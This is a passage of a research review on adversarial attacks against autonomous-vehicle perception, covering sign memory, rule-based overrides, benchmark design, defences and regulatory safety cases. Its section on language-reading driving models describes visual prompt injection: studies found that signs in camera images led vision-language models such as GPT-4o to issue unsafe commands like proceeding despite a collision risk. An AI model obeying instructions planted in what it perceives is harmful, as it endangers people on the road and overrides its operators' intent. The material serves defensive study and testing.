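For an attacker, this memory makes hiding harder and appearing easier. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could store it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. If an approach contains m independent moments, and the attack succeeds with probability h₁, h₂ and so on at each of them, then

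hiding succeeds overall with probability h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ,

while an appearing attack with probabilities a₁, a₂ and so on succeeds overall with probability

1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ).

The number of moments is d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to store a sign. A car that detects a sign from 30 metres, drives at 25 mph and stores a sign after 0.13 seconds (about four frames) has 20 moments. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment succeeds at all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. The appearing attack is therefore seven times as likely to fool the car, even though a frame-by-frame measure would rate the hiding attack nine times as effective.

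Real frames are correlated, however. Two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same sign at almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. Twenty frames may provide only as much evidence as four independent ones, or even one.

| Effective number of independent moments | Hiding, 90% at each | Appearing, 10% at each |
|---|---|---|
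| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Independence affects the size of the effect but not its direction. Nobody outside the carmakers knows t for a commercial car. The experiment shows only that one second is long enough.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied their formulas to detection rates measured on academic models, averaging over three driving speeds and over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. When the attacker knew the model, accounting for memory lowered the success rate of SIB's hiding attack from 87.1% frame by frame to 45.1%, RP2's from 56.8% to 6.6%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's appearing attack was less successful than its hiding attack frame by frame, but it reached 87.6% with memory. For attacks transferred to unknown models, SIB's estimated success rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

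The same calculation can change which attack improvements look worthwhile. One refinement raised RP2's frame-by-frame success as an appearing attack from under 70% to over 80%. When the calculation included memory, the estimate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because RP2 without the refinement already needed to succeed only once.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on commercial cars. Car 1 showed no memory of stop signs in any trial, yet it resisted all six attacks. Car 2's stop-sign function does have a memory, and it was the only function the attacks fooled. Memory helps only if the car detects the sign at least once, and Car 2 presumably never did. Differences between the detectors probably mattered at least as much, but nobody can check this without access to the carmakers' software.

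Appearing attacks, the untested direction, are more worrying than hiding attacks. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an average physical success rate of 83.3% for patterns that recognition systems mistake for real signs, over a range of distances, angles and light conditions. A car that stored such a false sign would keep it in memory until the car had driven past. Because of this memory, a filter or patch detector needs to restore a hidden sign at only one moment, but has to block a false sign at every moment.

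### Driving agents that overruled the fooled model

In the commercial tests, a person drove. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when software drives, in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They used the CARLA simulator and three complete driving agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for such software. They left the agents' code unchanged, so all of the original developers' controllers and safety rules stayed in place.

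The three agents steer using cameras, without LiDAR. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through. A PID controller, a standard feedback rule, converts these into steering and throttle. If the predicted path points too far away from the next GPS target on the route, either agent steers towards the target instead.

The attacker knew the weights of each agent's vision model but not the rules or the controller settings, and could place one printed patch that stayed the same throughout the drive. Wong, Li and colleagues tried to make the car stop and to make it steer the wrong way.

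The attack to make the car stop worked on all three agents, and the cars failed to complete their routes. A patch of random noise had no such effect on TCP, so the patch's pattern mattered, not just its presence. Neither the controllers nor the GPS rules prevented the stop. The GPS rules compare directions, so they would not catch a car that stops while facing the right way.

Steering attacks failed at first. On a straight road and at a right turn, the patches changed the direction that the vision model predicted, but the steering commands hardly changed. Wong, Li and colleagues then removed parts of the agents to find out what was blocking the attack:

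- With TCP's GPS rules disabled, the patches steered the car out of its lane.
- With NEAT's rules disabled, the car still made the turn correctly, probably because of its PID controller.
- When they replaced the model's predicted direction with a constant left turn and kept the rules, both agents stayed in their lanes. Even complete control of the model's predicted direction wasn't enough.
- When they forced the same constant turn on NEAT without the rules, the car left its lane. The controller had blocked the patch's weaker effect but let a steady false command through.

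They reported steering results only for TCP and NEAT. They also calculated that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

These results come from two places in one town. Daylight in the simulator bleached the patches' colours, so Wong, Li and colleagues switched off lighting effects on them. This made the patches easier to see than printed ones would be. The stopping attacks may therefore be harder to carry out on a real road.

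The steering results may be too favourable to the agents for different reasons. The simulator supplies accurate route targets, while ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane. The attacker also didn't know about the rule. If the rule takes over when the model's direction is more than 15° from the target, an attacker who keeps the error to 5° never triggers it. At 30 km/h, a car heading 5° off course drifts sideways by 0.73 metres a second, so a car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line in about 1.2 seconds. Wong, Li and colleagues didn't test patches designed to stay below such a limit.

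### Is the danger overstated?

These studies suggest that many papers have overstated the danger. Attacks that fooled a detector in most frames caused no stop-line violations, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect on commercial cars, and simple rules kept two driving agents in their lanes. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of published attacks, also found that errors with an indirect effect on planning, such as a missed traffic sign or a delayed detection, lead to braking or collisions only in carefully designed scenarios. It adds that many researchers test on a simple chain of detector, tracker and predictor, whereas real driving software such as Apollo and Autoware chooses among several algorithms to suit the situation.

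The same results also suggest that much of a vehicle's protection comes from parts that nobody designed for security. Carmakers include a sign memory so that drivers see the right speed limit at the right time. Trackers smooth over flickering detections, controllers make the ride steady, and the GPS rules correct a model's ordinary mistakes. An engineer might shorten the sign memory to clear false signs sooner, or drop a GPS rule because it causes errors in normal driving, as some of these rules do. Either change could remove a protection that nobody had recorded.

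The later parts of a driving system can also make an error worse. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on another vehicle shifted that vehicle's detected position by up to 0.70 metres. The error in its predicted path grew to about 3 metres, and the planner braked hard in 55.3% of cases on average with one set of prediction and planning software and 62.2% with another. Simulated vehicles also crashed in the earlier tests with the altered traffic cone and in Sahu and colleagues' tests of camera attacks.

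The two views concern different attackers, so they conflict less than they seem to. Most existing attacks on signs would probably fail against a complete vehicle, since their designers considered only the detector. When Wang, Luo and colleagues added knowledge of the vehicle to the attack, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Similarly, in tests of image defences, robustness often disappeared once an attacker took the defence into account. Nobody has yet reported an equally informed attack on the GPS rules or the commercial cars' memory, so it is unknown how well they would withstand one.

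A team can get some protection from such parts if it treats them as defences, which means recording which attacks each part blocks, repeating the tests with the part removed, and retesting whenever someone changes the part.

### What a shared benchmark would need

Every study above used its own vehicles, scenarios and definition of success, so it is impossible to say which driving system is safest under attack. A shared benchmark would need closed-loop tests and attacks designed for the particular system being tested. The following requirements are based on weaknesses in the published tests.

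1. *Complete systems.* Each entry should include the tracker, sign memory, planner, controller and override rules, along with the perception models. The entries should cover both modular and end-to-end designs, and some should combine cameras with LiDAR or radar. Developers should submit a fixed version before the attackers start.

2. *Several kinds of attacker.* One should have only a substitute model, a second should also be able to try attacks on the system and observe the result, and a third should know the entire system, including its rules. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied attackers with partial knowledge of a driving agent. All of them should work within physical limits on size, position and brightness.

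3. *Both hiding and appearing attacks.* Sign memory affects the two in opposite ways, so a test of one gives little information about the other.

4. *Comparison runs.* Each scenario should run without an attack and with a random pattern of the same size. Even an undisturbed simulated car strays from its path. *ReasonBreak* (2026) therefore subtracts this normal deviation and counts an attack as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold over a minimum number of consecutive steps. If a car normally strays by 0.2 metres and an attack moves it by 0.9, the excess is 0.7 metres.

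5. *Results at all three levels.* The same run should give the share of frames in which the model was wrong, what the planner received, and what the car did. Researchers could then see where an attack stopped, and repeat the run with that component disabled.

6. *Separate outcomes.* Collisions, lane departures, missed signs, unnecessary hard braking and unexplained stops call for different remedies. A single driving score mixes them together.

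7. *Scenarios that the entrants haven't seen.* These should vary speed, light, weather and location, with an estimate of how often each situation arises on real roads. Otherwise a team can tune its system to two streets, and a dramatic failure may depend on a situation that an attacker could rarely arrange.

8. *Enough runs.* If a car commits no violations in ten runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 runs without a violation.

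9. *Checks outside the simulator.* Organisers should repeat a sample of the scenarios with printed objects and real cameras, and some with a vehicle on a closed track. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the gap between fooled detectors and unaffected vehicles as a central reason for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

No public benchmark seems to meet these requirements. The closest is *MetAdv* (2025), a testing platform built on CARLA. It offers 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and can connect simulated scenes to real hardware or a whole vehicle. It also generates driving scenarios aimed at the system under test. But a library of known attacks such as PGD is only a starting point, as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. Someone still has to design attacks for each system's tracker, memory and rules.

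On other platforms, "adversarial" refers to a different problem. The closed-loop tests in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) challenge an end-to-end model with awkward manoeuvres by surrounding vehicles, but they don't attack the camera images. A system could therefore do well in these tests and still stop for an adversarial patch on the road.

Wong, Li and colleagues propose extending the CARLA Leaderboard so that some teams submit attacks and others submit driving agents. CARLA takes far fewer resources to use than Apollo or Autoware, which usually require researchers to build much of the system themselves, and its standard interface lets the same attack run against many agents. The paper's three agents date from 2021 and 2022, however, and use no LiDAR, so a new leaderboard would need more recent entries. It would also need a permanent archive, because the records of its agents' past performance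 disappeared when the CARLA Leaderboard moved to another website in 2025.

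## Protecting driving models that read language

The attacks in earlier sections make a model misperceive the scene. A driving model that understands language can also fail when it perceives everything correctly, because the words on a sign may change what it decides to do.

In a modular system, the detector reports objects from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". If someone holds up a board that says "proceed", the detector has no class for it, so the word never reaches the planner. A vision-language model has no such barrier. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write its output as

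y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)).

The vision encoder f_v turns the image I into a series of vectors, and f_t does the same for the developer's written prompt p. The language model f_l combines both to produce an output y, which may be an explanation, a command such as "stop" or, in a vision-language-action model, a path for the car. Nothing in this calculation separates the developer's words from words a stranger has placed in the image.

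Developers accept this because language helps with driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) credits language for the results of SimLingo, a model that links written instructions to driving actions. SimLingo had a leading score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Roads also have a lot of text that a car should obey, such as "road closed".

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the weakness as one of authority, because the model treats text that describes the scene as an order. This happens even when the camera works and the model reads the text correctly. Better perception doesn't fix this, and may make it worse by helping the model read more signs.

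### Why a filter leaves the words in place

Input smoothing relies on the attack having finer detail than the scene, which a written instruction doesn't have. In the earlier sign example, a small filter only softened the strokes of a digit at 10 metres, and a written command of similar size would stay just as legible. A much wider filter would make the command unreadable, but it would do the same to every genuine sign with letters of that size.

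In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured this on general-purpose AI agents that read images of documents. The table shows how often text in an image made the agent issue a command its user hadn't asked for. The last two rows show defences that don't change the image.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
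| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Telling the model to ignore commands in images | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Adding a transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Blurring helped one model a lot and the other two much less. These figures probably overstate how well all four defences work, because the attacks were designed for the undefended models. An attacker who expected blurring could use larger letters.

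### What the CHAI study tested

Burbano and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who can place a sign in the vehicle's view but can't touch the vehicle. The attacker can query the model in advance and knows the task and the developer's prompt. Each sign had to work across several images, since an attacker can't know exactly which frame the camera will capture.

The driving test used DriveLM, a research method that asks a model a chain of questions about six camera images and then asks for an action. Burbano and colleagues pasted signs into photographs of real streets and asked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, these questions. On the photographs used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command 81.8% of the time and InternVL 54.7%.

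The next table covers photographs and simulated scenes not used in the design, and a test with printed signs and a small robot car. "No sign" shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer without a sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM questions | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
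| Identifying a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The signs clearly caused the change for GPT-4o. InternVL often chose a dangerous action on the driving questions even without an attack, which is a reason not to let it drive at all. The signs raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points, and the reported margins of error, about 15 points either way, overlap.

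In the robot test, a second small vehicle blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o read the sign and identified the risk of a collision, but still commanded the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The success rates seem to count commands given in response to photographs from the car's camera, not actual crashes. The only closed-loop result comes from a simulation in which a sign diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

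Burbano and colleagues did not test any full-size vehicles, and they left models trained specifically for driving to future work. The 81.8% figure therefore applies to a general-purpose model answering driving questions, and can't be used to predict how often a sign would make a car on the road do something dangerous.

### When the signs failed

The signs' wording mattered most, but their appearance also had an effect. In the police-car task, signs with poorly chosen words never fooled GPT-4o, even after the researchers had optimised the colours. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, GPT-4o correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it proceeded when the same word appeared in different colours. In the landing task, well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% after optimisation.

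Signs designed for a single image also transferred poorly. On GPT-4o's landing task, their success rate was 84.4% on the images they were made for and 48.4% on new ones. Simulated rain had little effect on GPT-4o's landing decisions and lowered the signs' success rate in the police-car task from 91% to 80%. The rain results don't include the driving task.

Other experiments suggest that ordinary text rarely takes over a model by accident. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote plain instructions onto images for agents that edit pictures or control robots. In one comparison of seven models, misleading text succeeded at most 11.5% of the time. But most models also ignored useful warnings, so they were resisting text in general rather than distinguishing useful text from misleading text. The agents also had an explicit task from a user,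 which competed with the text. A driving model asked only what the vehicle should do next may give a sign more weight.

An operator can't rely on passers-by to report a malicious sign either, because they may not be able to read it. GPT-4o also followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. In another example, it followed the attacker's sign and turned left although a genuine stop sign was in view.

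### Faint changes to the camera image

Driving models that read language are also vulnerable to the older kind of attack. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues used a generative model to produce changes that are hard to see, and used them to attack SimLingo and Transfuser, which doesn't process language.

The attack requires a lot of access, although Zeng and colleagues call the attacker grey-box. The attacker needs gradients from the part of the model that processes images, which in practice means having that part's weights, though not those of the parts that plan the drive. The attacker must also be able to alter the camera images digitally. Zeng and colleagues suggest that printed versions could work on a road but didn't test any.

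Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten test routes in closed-loop simulation. When the attack altered one frame in ten, average route completion fell to 17.3%, with 1.5 collisions per route. Ordinary PGD, which made more visible changes, reduced completion to 23.1%. An attack that shifts colours reduced it to zero, but only because the car never set off. These effects are large, but ten routes is a small sample, and no run tested random changes of similar size.

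Each altered image took 6.7 seconds to compute on a powerful graphics card. A simulator can pause during the computation, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 93 metres in that time, so the image would no longer match the road.

Zeng and colleagues also claim that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their transfer results support this weakly. Images designed on SimLingo succeeded against Transfuser 12.8% of the time. Images designed on Transfuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time, but all six attacks tested in that direction scored between 45% and 51%. One of the six had succeeded at most 15.3% of the time against Transfuser, the model it was designed for, so its threefold higher rate against SimLingo is odd. SimLingo may drive badly on these images whatever the attack, and a result for unaltered images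 would settle the question.

*ReasonBreak* attacked Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two driving models that plan a path and write out their reasoning. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time against the first version and 48% against the second. Attacks on the meaning of the written reasoning succeeded 48 to 62% of the time against the first version and 40 to 44% against the second. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a plan is safe, since an attacker can target either one.

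### Separating scene text from commands

No defence against these attacks seems to have a published adaptive test on a driving model, so the results below show how well each one works against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

The simplest option is to remove all text from the image, but Chang and colleagues' filter blocked every helpful instruction as well as every misleading one. A car with such a filter would drive past a "road closed" sign. Checking who wrote the text doesn't solve this because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, a public street has no closed list of trusted people. For example, the car may need to obey a road worker with a handwritten board.

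Chang and colleagues propose three steps instead:

1. One model call lists all the text and symbols in the image.
2. A second call compares them with the user's instruction and judges whether they are helpful or misleading.
3. A third call plans the action, following the text if it is helpful and ignoring it otherwise.

With GPT-4o as the image editor, this reduced the success rate of misleading text to 0.7–5.3%, depending on the attack style, and the agent followed 81–100% of helpful text. The driving evidence is two edited street scenes. The system ignored an advertisement with the words "turn right" in one and stopped for a "road closed" sign in the other.

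If each of the three successive calls takes half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres before it has a plan. The second step also gives an attacker a new target, because it receives the attacker's words as typed text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that malicious instructions were about five times as effective against GPT-4o when typed as when shown in an image. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that an adaptive attacker would have to fool both the reading step and the judging step, which is harder. But a single well-worded sign might fool both, and they appear not to have tried to build one.

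Their method did much worse against faint noise computed with full knowledge of the planning model. This attack still succeeded 56% of the time. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 4%, or to 8% when the noise was designed to survive compression. But the attacker didn't use BPDA, which would have computed the noise through the compression step, so even the 8% may be far too low.

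*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces suspicious text in an image with unrelated words, repeats this with different words, and checks whether the model's two answers agree. On general image benchmarks, this corrected 68 to 75% of the wrong answers that attacks had caused, but made 0.5 to 1.1% of correct answers wrong. At that rate, a car that made one decision a second would get 18 to 40 more decisions wrong every hour. The method looks for text likely to affect the answer, which on a road includes every genuine speed limit sign.

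### Encoders that don't respond to text

Another approach changes the vision encoder. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the components that make CLIP, a widely used image encoder, sensitive to written words, and suppresses them without retraining. This could suit a driving system that reads official signs with a separate detector, because that detector only reports signs from a fixed list and can't pass on an attacker's sentence. The car would then be unable to read temporary notices that aren't on the list.

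An adversarially trained encoder may resist faint changes like those of Zeng and colleagues, but it does not address legible words in the scene, because an encoder that preserves the scene faithfully will preserve the words too.

### Checking the plan against the scene

The most promising defence for driving checks whether the planned action is safe given the pedestrians, vehicles and signals that other parts of the system have detected, so it doesn't need to determine whether a sign can be trusted. In the robot test, GPT-4o had already identified the risk of a collision, so the information needed to reject its plan was available.

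Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing when a sign causes its language model to plan to proceed. A separate detector reports a pedestrian stepping into the lane 6 metres ahead. Accelerating at 2 m/s², the car would reach the crossing point in 2.4 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane and would still be in it, so the check rejects the plan regardless of the sign. This check works like the rules that overrode the fooled models in the previous section.

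Developers could let text in the scene make the car slow down or stop, but never let it cancel a stop that a pedestrian or a red light requires. An attacker could still halt the car with a false "road closed" sign, which could also stop a human driver.

Some evidence for checks of this kind comes from robotics. *EnvTrap* (2026) reports that a safety module trained to consider the consequences of actions reduced hazardous outcomes in simulation and on physical robots, though the hazards came from rearranged objects rather than text.

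A plan check relies on accurate detections. If it shares a vision encoder with the language model, one attack could affect both. An adaptive test should therefore combine a misleading sign with an attack that hides a pedestrian. It should also include harmful plans that involve no collision, such as leaving the route.

### Whether cars on the road use these models

Chang and colleagues write that such systems are rapidly being adopted for driving, but their example, DriveVLM, is a research paper. None of these security studies establishes how many vehicles on the road in 2026 use a language model to choose manoeuvres, or what limits carmakers place on it.

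Whether the model selects the car's path matters more than any of the attack rates above. If it does, it might cause a crash by obeying a sign, which a model that only describes the scene to passengers can't do. A buyer should ask the supplier whether text from the camera can reach the part of the system that chooses the manoeuvre, which separate component can reject that part's plan, and what happened when testers attacked both together.

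## Turning test results into safety evidence

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, presents evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. In Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of new UN rules, the claim is that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

For adversarial examples, the weak part of a safety argument is usually the explanation of why the test results show that the vehicle is safe. A result such as "the detector found 97% of altered signs" is little evidence of the vehicle's safety unless the testers' stickers were as strong as an attacker's and detecting a sign makes the vehicle stop.

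### A short safety case for stop signs

The shuttle in the earlier threat model drives at up to 50 km/h and needs about 39 metres for a gentle stop. Its operator might make this claim:

*If someone puts one flat sticker on a stop sign, covering up to 10% of its face, the shuttle still stops at the line without braking harder than 3 m/s². It does so in at least 99% of approaches, in every combination of speed, light and weather in which it operates.*

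The argument is that the shuttle has two sources for the stop line, its camera and a stored map, and stops if either shows the line. The table's last column lists what seems to be missing from published research.

| Step in the argument | Evidence needed | Missing from published research |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% limit covers the stickers an attacker is likely to use | A threat analysis that includes the cost of larger stickers | Data on real attacks |
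| The camera system reports the sign at least 39 metres before the line | Adaptive attacks on this detector, with printed stickers, in all conditions | Adaptive tests on a commercial car's detector |
| If the camera misses the sign, the map supplies the stop line | Checks that the map is current and the shuttle's position accurate, including under attack | Tests that combine an altered sign with a false position |
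| The planner stops the shuttle in time | Closed-loop tests of the complete vehicle | Adaptive sign attacks on a full-size vehicle driving itself at normal speed |
| The added protection rarely makes the shuttle brake without cause | Hundreds of hours of ordinary driving | False alarms per hour for any consistency check |
| The shuttles on the road run software that passed these tests | Version records and repeated tests | Measurements of how routine updates change robustness |

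The operator can fill most of these gaps with its own tests. Three speeds, by day and night, in dry weather and rain, make twelve combinations. To support the 99% figure with 95% confidence, the shuttle needs about 300 failure-free approaches in each combination, or 3,600 in total. At two minutes per approach, the tests take 120 hours on a closed track and cover only the strongest sticker the testers could design. The first gap is harder to fill because nobody knows which stickers attackers will choose. The operator has to justify the 10% limit and report what happens when a sticker exceeds it.

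The map supports the claim less than it seems to, because an attacker can look for a new junction that isn't on it yet. If the sticker defeats the camera in 10% of approaches and the map lacks 1% of stop lines, the camera and map fail together in 0.1% of approaches, provided the failures are independent. At a junction the attacker chose because it was unmapped, the shuttle fails in 10% of approaches, so the claim is false.

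### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle, covers a camera that misreads a muddy sign but excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers those threats and requires a threat analysis, but doesn't prescribe specific technical solutions. A misread sign can therefore fall to the safety team if mud caused it and to the security team if a sticker did, so a company should make one team responsible for both.

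ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. Misreading a sign because of a sticker is an inadequate output, but the standard doesn't single out attackers. Its final draft has sections on assurance arguments, quantitative targets and the design of thresholds, so it offers a useful structure for a safety argument even where the security evidence must come from elsewhere.

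UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves developers to justify their own acceptance criteria. AI 100-2, from the US standards institute NIST, covers adversarial examples directly under the name "evasion attacks". It is a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defences, so a company can use it to check its threat model but can't get approval by following it.

Carmakers must meet the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) to have a vehicle's cybersecurity approved in countries that apply it. The regulation never mentions machine learning or adversarial examples, but its list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is a magnet that tampers with a gearbox sensor, and the matching countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which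 does not protect against a sticker on a public sign. Another entry is more relevant because it suggests comparing data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors.

The list isn't exhaustive, because carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk". They must protect the vehicle against the risks they identify and test that protection before approval. Published attacks on sign recognition make it hard to argue that altered signs aren't relevant. But the carmaker rates the risks, and the approval authority then tests a sample that concentrates on those rated high. If a carmaker rates altered signs low, perhaps nobody outside the company will test for them.

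The UK proposed changes to the threat list in April 2026. The summary in *UN R155* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs' online catalogue of vehicle regulation documents, lists false messages, injected code and denial of service, but no attacks on perception.

The EU AI Act is more explicit about adversarial examples, which Article 15 names among the inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk AI systems must have measures against such inputs where appropriate. However, Article 2 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products under the EU's vehicle type-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission must instead take such requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is an existing rule of this kind. Article 15 therefore affects type-approved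 vehicles only to the extent that the Commission carries its requirements over into the vehicle rules.

### Automated-driving rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. Under UN Regulation 185, participating countries accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26, which the United States, Canada and China supported, has the same requirements but no mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. The rules exclude driver-assistance systems, so they won't apply to sign recognition in a car that a person drives.

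Under the rules described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers will need a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer that wants to show resistance to adversarial examples will therefore have to do so mainly in the safety case.

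Much of the detail was still open in October 2026, as documents on GlobalAutoRegs show:

- The UK found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provisions for assessing them.
- Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own, because their decisions are hard to trace and reproduce.
- The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage AI, including their data, testing and updates. This would avoid AI tests for each product and renewed approval for each model update.
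- The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is taking comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance. Its 15 possible chapters include one on safety cases but none specifically on security.

A UN working group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is writing mandatory national standards based on the global rules. The Chinese standards will cover Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't.

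### Why accident rates can't measure the risk from an attacker

An operator might prefer to cite a good accident record instead of making a safety argument. The EU rules seem to support this, because the European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

An accident rate is an average over the situations a vehicle happens to meet. Write w(c) for the share of ordinary driving that takes place in situation c, and f(c) for the probability of failure there. Accident statistics estimate

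the sum of w(c) × f(c) over all situations c.

An attacker who can choose the situation c will look for the highest failure rate f(c) they can bring about, so the situation's normal frequency w(c) no longer matters. Suppose a shuttle misses a stop sign whenever a certain shadow falls across it, which happens on one approach in 10,000. If the shuttle passes 100 stop signs a day, it will fail about once every 100 days. It has a 61% chance of passing 5,000 signs without failing, but an attacker who reproduces the shadow can make it fail every time.

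The accident record contains even less information about adversarial stickers. If nobody has put such a sticker on a sign along the route, a million kilometres of driving includes no trials of the attack. Past attack rates are also a weak guide to future ones, and a sticker that fools one vehicle may fool every vehicle with the same software. The Korea Herald reports that the combined robotaxi fleet of China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles. A single weakness could therefore soon affect many vehicles at once.

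An overall comparison with human drivers can hide the danger from attacks. Suppose people cause 1.0 crashes per million kilometres and an automated fleet causes 0.5. If attacks added 0.2, the fleet would still look safer overall, at 0.7. But a human driver would probably stop at an altered stop sign, so in that situation the automated vehicle is far more dangerous. The EU definition refers to "comparable" situations as well as overall risk, and a safety case should report both comparisons.

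Near misses provide more data than crashes, but they have the same limitation. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). But if a vehicle calculates that distance with the perception system the attacker has fooled, the distance may look normal until the collision.

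### Evidence to use instead

An attack budget, such as the 10% sticker, defines the scope of the test. ISO/SAE 21434 can help justify the budget because it rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A sticker that anyone can print and apply in a minute rates as easy on nearly all of these, so the budget should include it even if nobody has reported such an attack. The safety case should also show how quickly the results worsen beyond the budget, since a 12% sticker might make one shuttle fail in 2% of approaches and another in 80%.

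Independent testers then attack the system within that budget, following the adaptive procedure described earlier. Under Regulation 155, the approval authority or its technical service must already test some of the carmaker's security measures, alone or with the carmaker. The regulation requires assessors to have cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk, but UNECE doesn't mention machine-learning expertise. An assessor without that expertise could easily accept a robust-accuracy figure measured with a weak attack.

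Monitoring can reveal attacks that the testers didn't think of. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to monitor vehicles for attacks and keep the data investigators need to analyse them. For perception, this should include raw sensor data from before and after an event, because a list of detected objects can't show a sign that the detector missed. Reporting rules may not cover these attacks. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should report threats to safety-relevant electronic control units. A sticker on a road sign leaves the electronics untouched, so a manufacturer could conclude it has nothing to report.

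A safe fallback limits the harm when the system detects a problem. The EU rules call this a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop in a safe condition. It works against a covered camera if a consistency check detects the covering, but a hidden stop sign may trigger no alarm, in which case the fallback never starts. An attacker can also trigger the fallback on purpose. The safety case therefore needs to show how often attacks go undetected and where the vehicle stops when the system detects one.

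### Retesting after a model update

This evidence applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Training a detector on new images changes its weights, and adjusting a tracker changes how many missed frames the vehicle can tolerate. Either change can remove protection against adversarial examples, even if ordinary accuracy improves.

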